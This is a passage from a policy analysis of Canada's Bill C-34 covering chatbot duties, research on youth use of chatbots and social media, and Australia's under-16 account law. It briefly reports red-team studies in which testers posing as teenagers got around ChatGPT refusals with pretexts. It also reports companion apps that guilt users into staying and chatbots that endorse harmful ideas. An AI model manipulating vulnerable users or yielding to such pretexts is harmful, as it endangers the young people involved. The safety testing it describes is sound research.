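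The missing factors matter most to small operators. A ten-person company using someone else's model has to take "adequate" measures, just as OpenAI does, and section 49 does not require the Commission to consider the difference between them. The Commission would have to consider a company's ability to pay only when setting a penalty, after deciding that the company had broken the law. Under the equivalent duty for social media, it would consider a small operator's limited capacity when deciding whether the operator had complied.

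For users, the larger problem is that a chatbot may refuse too much. If a 16-year-old recovering from an eating disorder asks how to talk to her doctor about it, the operator risks a penalty for a harmful answer, but nothing in section 49 discourages a refusal. Neilson expects companies to make their models more cautious, and this is the strongest part of his argument.

MediaPolicy.ca reported that Taylor Owen of McGill University, defending limits on what platforms promote, asked Conservative MPs at committee, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" His argument is much weaker for chatbots, because their users have asked for the information. Only the social media section has the protection for expression, but it would make more sense for the chatbot section to have it.

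The Commission could fix only part of this. Section 18 requires it to consider expression when it writes rules or guidelines, and the Act's stated purposes include letting people benefit from chatbots. The Commission could also publish guidelines on what "adequate" means. But it can make binding regulations about the factors only for section 32 and the labelling rule, not for sections 49 and 53.

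Parliament should copy the factors and the protection for expression into both sections. It should also adopt arcanistzed's proposals to consider how often a measure wrongly restricts harmless conversations and how much control the operator has over its model. The clause on expression would need to cover what users can receive from a chatbot as well as what they write.

### Responses and the missing age limit

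The companies with the most at stake do not appear to have commented publicly on these sections. OpenAI might argue against section 49 by adapting the free-speech defence that McIntyre reported from the American lawsuits, but that defence rests on US law. Josh Tabish of Chamber of Progress, a tech lobby group, told BetaKit that parts of the bill were an "important step toward making the internet safer", but he opposed bans. For chatbots, his position roughly implies duties without an age limit.

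Child-safety advocates had wanted the law to cover chatbots from the start. CP24's *Child advocates call for online harms bill covering AI chatbots, gaming* (2026) reported that Children First Canada's founder, Sara Austin, and about a dozen children called for this on Parliament Hill in April. In November, a pediatrician urging the government to pass the bill quickly raised concerns about both chatbots and social media, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

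Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press in a story carried by CKOM that the bill was an important first step whose effectiveness depended on the details. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, called the whole bill a risky "trust us" bet. For chatbots, both are reacting to how much the bill leaves to be decided later.

The details have received little attention since. Geist (2026) wrote in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* that his opening remarks to the committee on 1 December were about the account ban, online hate and the many issues left to regulation. No MP appears to have proposed a minimum age for chatbots, and the amendments that MediaPolicy.ca discusses do not include one.

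The Commission probably could not add an age limit for chatbots by itself. The government's summary says that protections for younger users of regulated services "can include minimum age restrictions for accounts", but it describes an age limit only for social media. Section 21 allows the Commission to set design features, and excluding everyone under 16 is probably not a design feature. Section 27 also sets an explicit age limit for social media, which suggests that a limit for chatbots would need equally clear wording.

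The simplest amendment would extend the account rule and its exemption to chatbot services that Cabinet names. Cabinet could then leave ChatGPT open to under-16s but bar them from holding accounts with companion apps until the operators showed they had adequate safeguards. The amendment would also have to cover use without an account, because otherwise a companion app could let a 15-year-old chat without signing up. The committee's chair might rule that any such change goes beyond the principle the House approved at second reading, so the government would do well to settle that question before the committee considers amendments.

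## What studies show about young people, social media and chatbots

Officials said in June that there was less robust evidence of harm from chatbots than from social media, and they were right that there is less research on chatbots. Psychologists have studied teenagers on social media for well over a decade, while ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. But researchers still haven't settled how much social media harms the average teenager. Research on chatbots is thin, though it already shows a wide gap between how companion chatbots and general assistants respond when a young user is in trouble.

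### How many young people use chatbots

In Ontario, 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 filled out anonymous surveys between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for relationship advice, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. The students came from only four school boards, so the figure may not hold for the rest of Canada.

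The best representative surveys are American. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a polling firm's March survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Two-thirds had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12 and 71% of those aged 13 to 15. Most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, as NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) notes, so many of the younger children were using products they were officially too young for.

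*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in autumn 2025, found that 64% used chatbots. In the survey, 57% had used them to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). For most teenagers, then, the chatbot ban that Liberal members voted for would mainly have taken away a search and homework tool.

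Estimates of how many young people seek emotional support from chatbots vary widely. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked people aged 12 to 21 about mental health advice. The Jed Foundation, an American suicide prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students at 21 schools and districts it works with.

| Survey | Respondents | Share | What the share covers |
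|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US, aged 13 to 17 | 12% | Emotional support or advice |
| McBain and colleagues | US, aged 12 to 21 | 19% | Mental health advice |
| University of Ottawa | Ontario, grades 4 to 12 | 21% | Help with feelings or relationships |
| Common Sense Media | US, aged 9 to 17 | About 32% | Discussing feelings or personal problems with any AI |
| The Jed Foundation | US, aged 9 to 17 | Nearly two-thirds | Schoolwork plus company or help when stressed, lonely or anxious |

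Differences in question wording explain much of the spread. A student who asks ChatGPT whether she will pass chemistry probably counts in the last row but not in the first. Use also seems to be growing. AJMC (2026) reported that McBain and colleagues' figure was up from 13% a year earlier, and that about 92% of those who had sought advice found it helpful. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good, though.

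The most quoted figure, that nearly three in four American teenagers have used AI companions, comes from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that the survey defined companions as digital friends or characters but also counted ChatGPT and Claude. The figure therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of teenagers use products like Character.AI.

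### Are chatbots making young people unhappy?

In the Ontario study, 57.7% of students who sought emotional support from chatbots met the criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of other students. After the researchers accounted for demographics, loneliness, use of AI for schoolwork and whether students felt that they mattered to others, the rate was 26% higher among those who sought support from chatbots.

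Much of the original gap may therefore exist because lonely students are more likely both to struggle and to turn to chatbots. But if chatbots had made some of those students lonely, adjusting for loneliness would hide part of the harm. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, thinks that using AI this way may be a sign that a young person needs more human support. If so, barring that person from chatbots would not address the underlying problem.

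Common Sense Media also found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that, according to preliminary data, young people with worse mental health seek out AI, and using it may then make their problems worse.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged had lower well-being, which the study linked mainly to spending less time with other people in person. How much someone used the app at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. The follow-up survey measured later use, time with other people and final well-being all at once, so the same result would appear if people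 became unhappy, stopped seeing friends and then chatted more. The 63% of the original group missing from the follow-up may also have included the people who did best or worst.

### What the randomized trials found

In a randomized trial, researchers assign treatments at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The main trials of chatbots and loneliness have not focused on children.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people with an average age of 40 talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the trial's best-known result, but time spent was not randomized, because participants chose how long to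 continue past five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the topics and whether people typed or spoke. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how four weeks without one would have affected them.

In the randomized part, after adjusting for time spent, people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but less dependent on the chatbot. A second paper from the trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), found that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to receive it.

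*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had participants either chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the word games proved more habit-forming than Replika. But with only 183 participants, about 90 in each group, the trial could easily have missed a harm or benefit too small to move the average person past about two-thirds of the comparison group.

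The largest trials suggest that a chatbot's manner matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had a single conversation.

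At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the warm versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health. These are fairly mild signs of attachment rather than injury. Nobody knows whether a 13-year-old would react more strongly.

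Participants became most attached to moderately warm versions. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that ordinary AI models were becoming warmer. Most of the participants who had used AI for company or emotional support before the trial had used general assistants rather than companion apps. Pausing only companion apps would otherwise be the best way to narrow the ban, but it would leave much of this use unaffected.

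*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) comes closest to the age group in the Canadian proposals. It showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot conversation about a problem at school. In one, the chatbot talked like a caring friend, and in the other it was kind but made clear that AI has no feelings. Participants felt closer to the friend-like version (3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8) but found the two similarly helpful. Those who preferred the friend-like version had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety.

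Participants only read the conversations, so the experiment cannot show whether a friendly chatbot makes anyone dependent. It does suggest that a plainer manner might make a chatbot less of a substitute friend without making its advice less useful. The Commission could try this under section 21, which lets it require design features for children, but the loneliest teenagers may then look for a warmer app.

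Some companies deliberately make their chatbots harder to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used tactics such as guilt when a user said goodbye. Bill C-34's provision on manipulative emotional engagement would probably cover the worst of these tactics, and the Commission could use similar audits to check for them.

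### When researchers pose as teenagers

Researchers can test a chatbot's safety without putting a child at risk by posing as one. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) presented 25 popular chatbots with three simulated teenage health emergencies in the first half of 2025. Two pediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

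| | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 83% | 22% |
| Recognized that the teenager needed more help | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific service | 73% | 11% |

This is the strongest evidence for treating companion chatbots differently from assistants. The sample is small and the emergencies were scripted, but gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Companies' age limits offered little protection. Nine of the 15 companions set a minimum age of 18, but only five had any procedure for checking ages, and the researchers counted typing in a date of birth as a check.

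In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as distressed teenagers and proposed harmful or unwise ideas to ten therapy and companion bots to see whether they would object. The bots endorsed about a third of the ideas.

General-purpose assistants have failed some tests too. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as three 13-year-olds and send ChatGPT 20 scripted prompts each, and that about half of the replies were harmful. When ChatGPT refused, the testers sometimes tried again with an excuse, such as needing the answer for a presentation. The test therefore shows how a determined teenager could get around the safeguards, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary one would see a harmful reply. In a gentler test, *How do Artificial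 Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* found that two chatbots answered questions about weight and appearance supportively and discouraged drastic steps.

*Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports that Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory spent four months testing chatbots including ChatGPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI, using teen accounts where possible. The chatbots often responded well in short exchanges, but Common Sense Media (2025) found that they did much worse in longer ones, where they missed warning signs spread over many messages. A regulator that tests chatbots only with single questions would therefore miss these failures.

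None of this research observed real children. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed the studies and found none that followed young users to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide or their chances of getting help. The four reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, a crisis service staffed by people. They cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None of them had used the crisis lines the chatbots recommended, and some found the referral distressing. This is another reason to test different ways of carrying out the section 51 duty before choosing one.

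### Are newer models safer?

Zuromski and colleagues found that recent AI models respond much better than earlier ones when a young person openly discloses a crisis. These newer models still have trouble with hints and ambiguity, which are common in the way teenagers talk.

Tests of OpenAI's models have produced conflicting results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 120 prompts each to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o, and found GPT-5 worse, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Futurism reported OpenAI's objection that the group had used its programming interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. The objection is fair because teenagers mostly use the app, but other companies build products on that interface.

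korabench's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* found a gain of nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 with new rules for users under 18, as Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, described. But two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, did worse. Anthropic's models improved steadily, while Google's Gemini 3 models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok lost about 11 points over three releases. OpenAI has released newer models since. A safety plan that describes last year's model may say little about this year's, so the Commission should require operators to repeat their child-safety tests whenever they change the model.

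In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Hints that the user was a child raised the models' scores by 9% to 47%, and stating the child's age raised them by a further 10% to 30%. These results are an argument for estimating the ages of chatbot users, despite the loss of privacy. They also suggest a simpler option, which is to give every user the child-safe answer unless there is a good reason not to, though adults would find some of those answers too cautious.

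In July, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that the AI answers in Google Search repeatedly missed signs that a child was in crisis, and that parents and schools could not turn the answers off. Three-quarters of the children in its March survey had used AI search summaries, more than had used chatbots. C-34's chatbot duties probably do not cover these summaries, because they cannot simulate a lasting relationship, which is part of the bill's definition of a chatbot.

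Common Sense Media campaigns for restrictions on companion chatbots, and its testing institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it evaluates, according to its *Youth AI Safety Institute*. The campaigning could bias its evaluations against chatbots, and the funding could bias them in favour. Brewster and colleagues' blinded ratings are more reliable for comparing companions with assistants.

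### Chatbots and learning

Miller defended letting children use chatbots partly because of the role chatbots play in education. About a quarter of the teenagers in McClain and colleagues' survey said chatbots had been extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, and 3% said they had been of little or no help, but these answers don't show whether chatbots helped them learn.

In a trial published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without GPT-4, then sat an exam without AI help. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on the exam than students who had never had one. Students with a version that gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice, and the loss on the exam largely disappeared.

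Both versions used the same model, and many of the students were close in age to those the Canadian ban would have covered. The trial therefore supports Miller's claim only for chatbots that make students do the work. C-34 doesn't require chatbots to do this, and the Commission would have to decide whether weaker learning is a harm its design rules can address. In the Common Sense Media survey, 16% of children who used AI for homework had difficulty starting or finishing it without AI, which suggests that some already rely on AI too much.

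### How strong is the link with social media?

The very large number of studies on social media is hard to interpret. In 2024 Luisa Fassi of the University of Cambridge and colleagues pooled 143 of them, covering about 1.1 million adolescents. The correlation between time on social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression was 0.08 among young people with diagnosed or suspected mental health conditions, and similar among adolescents in general.

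A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect one. If the correlation between social media use and depressive symptoms were 0.1, and both followed bell curves, then among 1,000 teenagers, about 266 of the 500 heavier users would have more symptoms than the typical teenager, compared with 234 of the 500 lighter users. With a link this weak, knowing how much time a girl spends on TikTok would barely help a doctor guess whether she is depressed.

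A small effect can still matter across a country. Researchers measure the effects of trials in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people differ. Suppose that 10% of teenagers were depressed and that leaving social media improved every teenager's symptoms by 0.1 standard deviations. The share who were depressed would fall to about 8.4%, which is roughly 16,000 fewer teenagers per million. The change would be too small for a parent to notice in one child, but a health minister might consider it well worth having. The calculation holds only if social media causes the symptoms.

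Two large studies that followed children of roughly the age the proposals cover disagree about whether heavier social media use precedes depressive symptoms. In 2025 Jason Nagata of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues published data on nearly 12,000 American children followed for three years from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above their own usual level, they tended to have slightly more depressive symptoms a year later, but more symptoms did not predict more use. Because the researchers compared each child with themselves, they could rule out stable differences such as family income as the explanation, but not changes that happened at the same time, such as a falling-out with friends.

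Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 students aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression later. The study relied on children's own reports of their use, which are often inaccurate. It also provided little information about what children saw, which may matter more than how long they spent online.

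### Trials of using social media less

Experiments should show whether social media affects well-being, but few have involved children. In a 2024 review of 27 experiments, Christopher Ferguson of Stetson University found an average effect on well-being too small to distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who favours age limits, and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the review mixed breaks of a day or a week with longer ones. Heavy users may feel worse for the first few days of a break. In Haidt and Rausch's reanalysis, longer trials tended to show benefits. Their objection is reasonable, but they chose how to group the trials after seeing the results.

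In one of the longer trials, conducted in Canada, Christopher Davis and Gary Goldfield studied 220 people aged 17 to 25 with symptoms of anxiety or depression, and limited half of them to an hour a day on social media for three weeks. Symptoms fell more in that group than in the other. But all the participants were too old for the under-16 account rule to affect them. They also knew which group they were in, so those who expected the limit to help may have reported that it did.

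A Danish trial studied much younger children. Researchers assigned half of 89 families, with 181 children and adolescents in total, to cut their leisure screen time to three hours a week per person for two weeks. The children's behavioural and emotional difficulties fell by about half a standard deviation compared with the other group, far more than in most trials with adults. But the parents rated their own children, and the families gave up television and games as well as social media. Most of the children were also too young to use social media much. The trial is therefore better evidence about reducing a family's screen time than about closing a 15-year-old's Instagram account.

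### Why Haidt and Odgers disagree

Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s, and that nobody under 16 should have social media. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in a review of the book in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt described and mostly found small or mixed ones. In her view, young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently.

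Haidt, like Odgers, accepts that the average correlations between social media use and poor mental health are small, but he thinks the averages hide larger effects on girls and heavy users. He also sees the timing as evidence, because depression rose among teenagers in several countries as smartphones spread. Odgers finds the timing unconvincing because many other things changed too, and she worries that blaming phones will distract governments from causes they could treat. A committee of the US National Academies was closer to her view, concluding in its report on adolescent health that the research did not show social media changing health across the whole population.

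Recent Ontario figures slightly weaken the argument that social media and chatbots cause distress because distress rose as they spread. Among Ontario students in grades 7 to 12, the share with moderate to serious psychological distress fell from 51% in 2023 to 46% in 2025, according to CHCH's *Percentage of Ontario youth struggling with mental health back to pre-COVID level*. Social media remained available during those two years, and chatbots were spreading quickly. The recovery from the pandemic probably explains more of the fall than either technology does.

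Haidt and Odgers also differ over who should have to prove their case. Haidt treats social media as a consumer product that companies should show to be safe before they offer it to children. Odgers wants evidence that a restriction will help before governments impose it. More studies of average effects would not resolve that disagreement. On the present evidence, a small average harm is more likely than none, and some children are probably harmed much more. This is a good reason to make platforms change the features that harm those children, but a weaker reason to close every young user's account, because most would gain little and some would lose a good deal.

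### Who would lose something

In a Pew survey of 1,391 American teenagers in autumn 2024, 74% said social media made them feel more connected to what was going on in their friends' lives. Almost half thought it was mostly bad for people their age, but only 14% thought it was mostly bad for themselves. Some must be underestimating the effect on themselves or overestimating it on others.

The case that social media helps young people is strongest for those who can't find support nearby. A 2022 review of 26 studies by Matthew Berger and colleagues found that LGBTQ youth used social media to meet peers, explore their identity and get support. Most of the studies were small or looked at a single point in time, so they do not show that the support improved mental health. Still, a gay 14-year-old in a town with no other openly gay teenagers has few other ways to find that support. Under the account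 rule, he could still read what a platform shows to logged-out visitors, but he could not post or reply, which is how people find friends there.

Young people in similar situations also turn to chatbots more. In the Ontario study, racialized and gender-diverse students were more likely than their white or male peers to seek emotional support from AI. Mental Health Research Canada's *Who's Using AI for Mental Health Support in Canada?* found in a 2025 poll of 4,666 people that 2SLGBTQIA+ respondents used AI mental health tools about 1.5 times as often as others. These findings show which groups a ban on chatbots would affect most, but not whether using chatbots leaves those groups better or worse off, which researchers have barely begun to study.

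### When everyone leaves at once

In most of the trials, a few people give up social media while their friends stay on it. They may miss invitations and jokes, so the trial can make quitting look worse than it would be if the whole class quit together. Bendayan makes a similar point in saying that teenagers feel they have no choice. A ban could therefore help more than the trials suggest. It could also do more harm, because a teenager who takes a three-week break can then go back to her online friends, while a 13-year-old under the account rule would have to wait three years.

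The best evidence on whole groups comes from a platform's arrival rather than a ban. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' mental health before and after it reached each campus. They estimated that its arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, close to the effect in the depression example above. The students were adults, and Facebook then had none of the short videos and few of the recommendations that worry parents now.

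Amy Orben of Cambridge and colleagues have planned a trial in Bradford, England, in which students aged 12 to 15 would limit their social media use together with others in their school year. The trial would cover the relevant ages and account for the effect of friends, but it would limit use rather than close accounts, and the students would have agreed to take part. Researchers can study the effects on teenagers who have not agreed only in places that have passed a law, starting with Australia. No trial has tested taking chatbots away from a whole group of teenagers.

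## Australia's under-16 law after its first year

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to require large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Three to four months later, about 70% of the children who had held accounts still had at least one. The first year therefore provides much more evidence about how platforms enforce an age limit than about what happens to teenagers who leave social media.

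### What the law requires

Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. Parents cannot consent to an exception, but the law does not penalize parents or children if a child keeps an account. As under C-34, children can still see whatever a platform shows people who are not logged in.

The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), considers that the law covers ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) explains that this list is only the regulator's view. Each company must work out whether its service meets the legal definition, and a court settles disputes unless the communications minister has made a rule on the point. Bluesky, Yubo and several other services have told eSafety that they think the law covers them. Before the law took effect,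 the minister excluded some types of service, including messaging apps and online games.

The minister narrowed the definition again on 25 March 2026. The law now covers a platform only if it recommends material based on information about the user, or gives logged-in users features such as an endless feed or disappearing posts. eSafety checked the ten platforms against the new definition and found that all of them still met it.

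Whether a company has taken "reasonable steps" depends on its systems. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from 31 March, stresses that finding 14-year-olds on a platform does not prove a breach. The regulator has to show that the company's age checks and other processes were inadequate as a whole, given its service and the available technology. In its guidance, eSafety tells platforms not to rely on the age a user types in and recommends a series of checks, with a stronger one whenever there is reason to doubt the first. The law also bars platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age.

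At first the maximum penalty was A$49.5 million. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double it to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). By October it had risen to A$109.2 million, or about US$76 million, according to 凤凰网's *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026), a Chinese report on Bloomberg's interview with the communications minister, Anika Wells. The extra A$10.2 million probably reflects inflation, because Australia sets fines in penalty units whose dollar value rises with prices.

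### Why removed accounts are a poor measure

eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* reported in January that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million under-16 accounts in the first half of December 2025. The companies supplied the figures in response to legally enforceable notices. In March they reported more than 300,000 further accounts, and the Australian Government now cites a figure of 5 million. Meta counted 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts over the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

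Australia has only about 2 million children aged 10 to 15. In eSafety's survey of that age group, the share with an account fell by 10.3 percentage points. That would be roughly 200,000 children, or about one for every 25 accounts.

Both figures can be right. Many children had accounts on several platforms, and some had more than one on the same platform. Platforms also had to close unused accounts, because children could otherwise have switched to them. Where one login opens several of a company's services, the company may have restricted a child's access to a platform the child had never visited. The March figure also includes attempts to open new accounts. If a platform closes the same child's account three times, the total rises by three even though the child is still on the platform.

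eSafety itself warns against using the totals to judge compliance. They show that platforms did something, but only a survey of children or their parents can show how many children no longer have an account.

### How many children still have accounts

eSafety has published two surveys. The first asked 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, in January and February, whether their child had an account before the law and whether the child still had one. The second is part of a two-year evaluation that eSafety is running with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. It put the same questions to the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law and again three months after it began. A separate study by the University of Newcastle, in New South Wales, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over a similar period. The *BMJ* published it in June, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for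 under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

| Survey | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, parents, January to February 2026 | Child has an account | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| eSafety, children, March to April 2026 | Has an account and used the platform in the past four weeks | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| eSafety, children, March to April 2026 | Used an age-restricted platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
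| University of Newcastle, three months after the start | Under-16s still using restricted platforms | Not reported by Xinhua | Over 85% |

Parents reported a much larger fall than children did. The parents' survey covered a wider age range and ran earlier, which may explain part of the gap, but some parents probably don't know what their children are doing. Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% before the law to 33.3% after. For children aged 10 to 12, it reached 49.1%. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may assume that the law has stopped it. Canada should therefore survey children as well as parents when it measures the effect of its own rule.

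In the children's survey, 37% of all the children had an account both before and after, 13% went from having one to having none, and 5% had one only afterwards. Most of the 13% still looked at an age-restricted platform without an account. Only 3% of all the children had lost their accounts and also stopped using these platforms.

These results help explain OpenMedia's statement to Canadian MPs that 70% to 85% of under-16s were still on social media. The lower figure is close to the share of former account holders who kept an account, and the higher one is close to the share of all children using a platform in any way. The range does not show that 70% to 85% of Australian children have accounts.

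### How common evasion is

Of the children who still had an account, 50.2% said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account that listed their age as 16 or older, and 18.2% said the age check had got their age wrong. Children could give more than one reason.

Deliberately evading the checks was less common. About 12% of those with accounts said they had got around a check on their own and 10.9% with a parent's help, while 8.5% had opened a new account after losing one. In the Newcastle study, 15% to 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account, and 9% to 29% reported using someone else's.

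These rates could rise if platforms start checking ages properly, because many children have not yet needed to try getting around the checks. The current figures are good evidence that platforms were doing too little in March, but they do not show that a strict age check would keep most children out.

eSafety's compliance update describes several failures by companies. Some let children repeat an age check far more often than the firms supplying it recommend. At least one invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take a check in case their listed age was wrong. Parents who reported their own child's account could run into demands for proof, such as a letter from a lawyer. eSafety did not find many people over 16 wrongly shut out, but that is less reassuring than it sounds, because platforms that check few people will also wrongly reject few.

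### Where young people went

The share of children using messaging services daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share gaming online daily rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Pinterest, which is not on eSafety's list, grew from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the photo-sharing app BeReal grew from 0.2% to 2.2%. Two platforms on the list also gained young users, with Reddit rising from 6.1% to 9.4% and the streaming site Kick from 0.2% to 1.1%.

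The law may not have caused all of this. The first survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and the second during term, when classmates have more to message each other about. In its March update, eSafety reported brief increases in downloads of some newer apps but no significant migration to them. It thinks children don't stay on the smaller apps because too few of their friends use them.

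Children did not report using AI chatbots, assistants or companions significantly more often than before. This is some of the first evidence on whether closing children's social media accounts leads them to use chatbots more. The question matters for Canada because C-34 would restrict children's access to social media but leave chatbots open to them. The test is weak, though, because most children who had social media accounts kept them.

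### Investigations but no fines

By the end of March, eSafety had sent 23 legally enforceable requests for information to the ten platforms and was investigating five of them: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of these cases by the middle of the year. The investigations were still going on at the end of July.

The government responded with a bill, reported in June, to double the fines and give eSafety stronger powers to collect evidence, including board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). By October, eSafety could also summon current and former employees for questioning. On 19 October, Wells said that she expected legal action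 against all five platforms and that the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was "now using those powers to prepare her case" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

Ten months after the law began, the regulator, eSafety, was still preparing its first case. Reuters' report on Meta's anniversary figures, carried by the Straits Times, mentions no lawsuit by eSafety and no fine. In October, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026) reported a class action, which is separate from any eSafety case.

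The delay has a legal cause as well as a political one. Counting underage accounts is fairly easy, but proving that a company's systems were unreasonable requires evidence, most of it held by the company, of what its engineers could have done, what that would have cost and what managers knew.

### First results on children's lives

eSafety's evaluation found no change after three months in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress or general wellbeing. Children spent about as much time as before with friends in person, on sport and with their families. They did more homework, but eSafety notes that the time of year could explain this. Arguments between parents and children over technology were also about as frequent as before, although parents of 10- to 12-year-olds reported fewer over social media.

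The only data on bullying so far comes from complaints. eSafety saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying or intimate images involving under-16 accounts in January and February 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. Complaints are a rough measure of bullying because most bullied children never contact a regulator, and publicity about the law may have encouraged more of them to do so.

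The law had made no difference to 65.4% of children, by their own account, while 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Before it began, 43.8% had expected a negative effect. Those who felt worse off mostly found it harder to keep in touch with friends or missed the entertainment. Others mentioned better relationships or less pressure to be online. School representatives told eSafety in March that the harm they had feared for vulnerable children over the summer had not appeared, although teachers see little of their students in the holidays.

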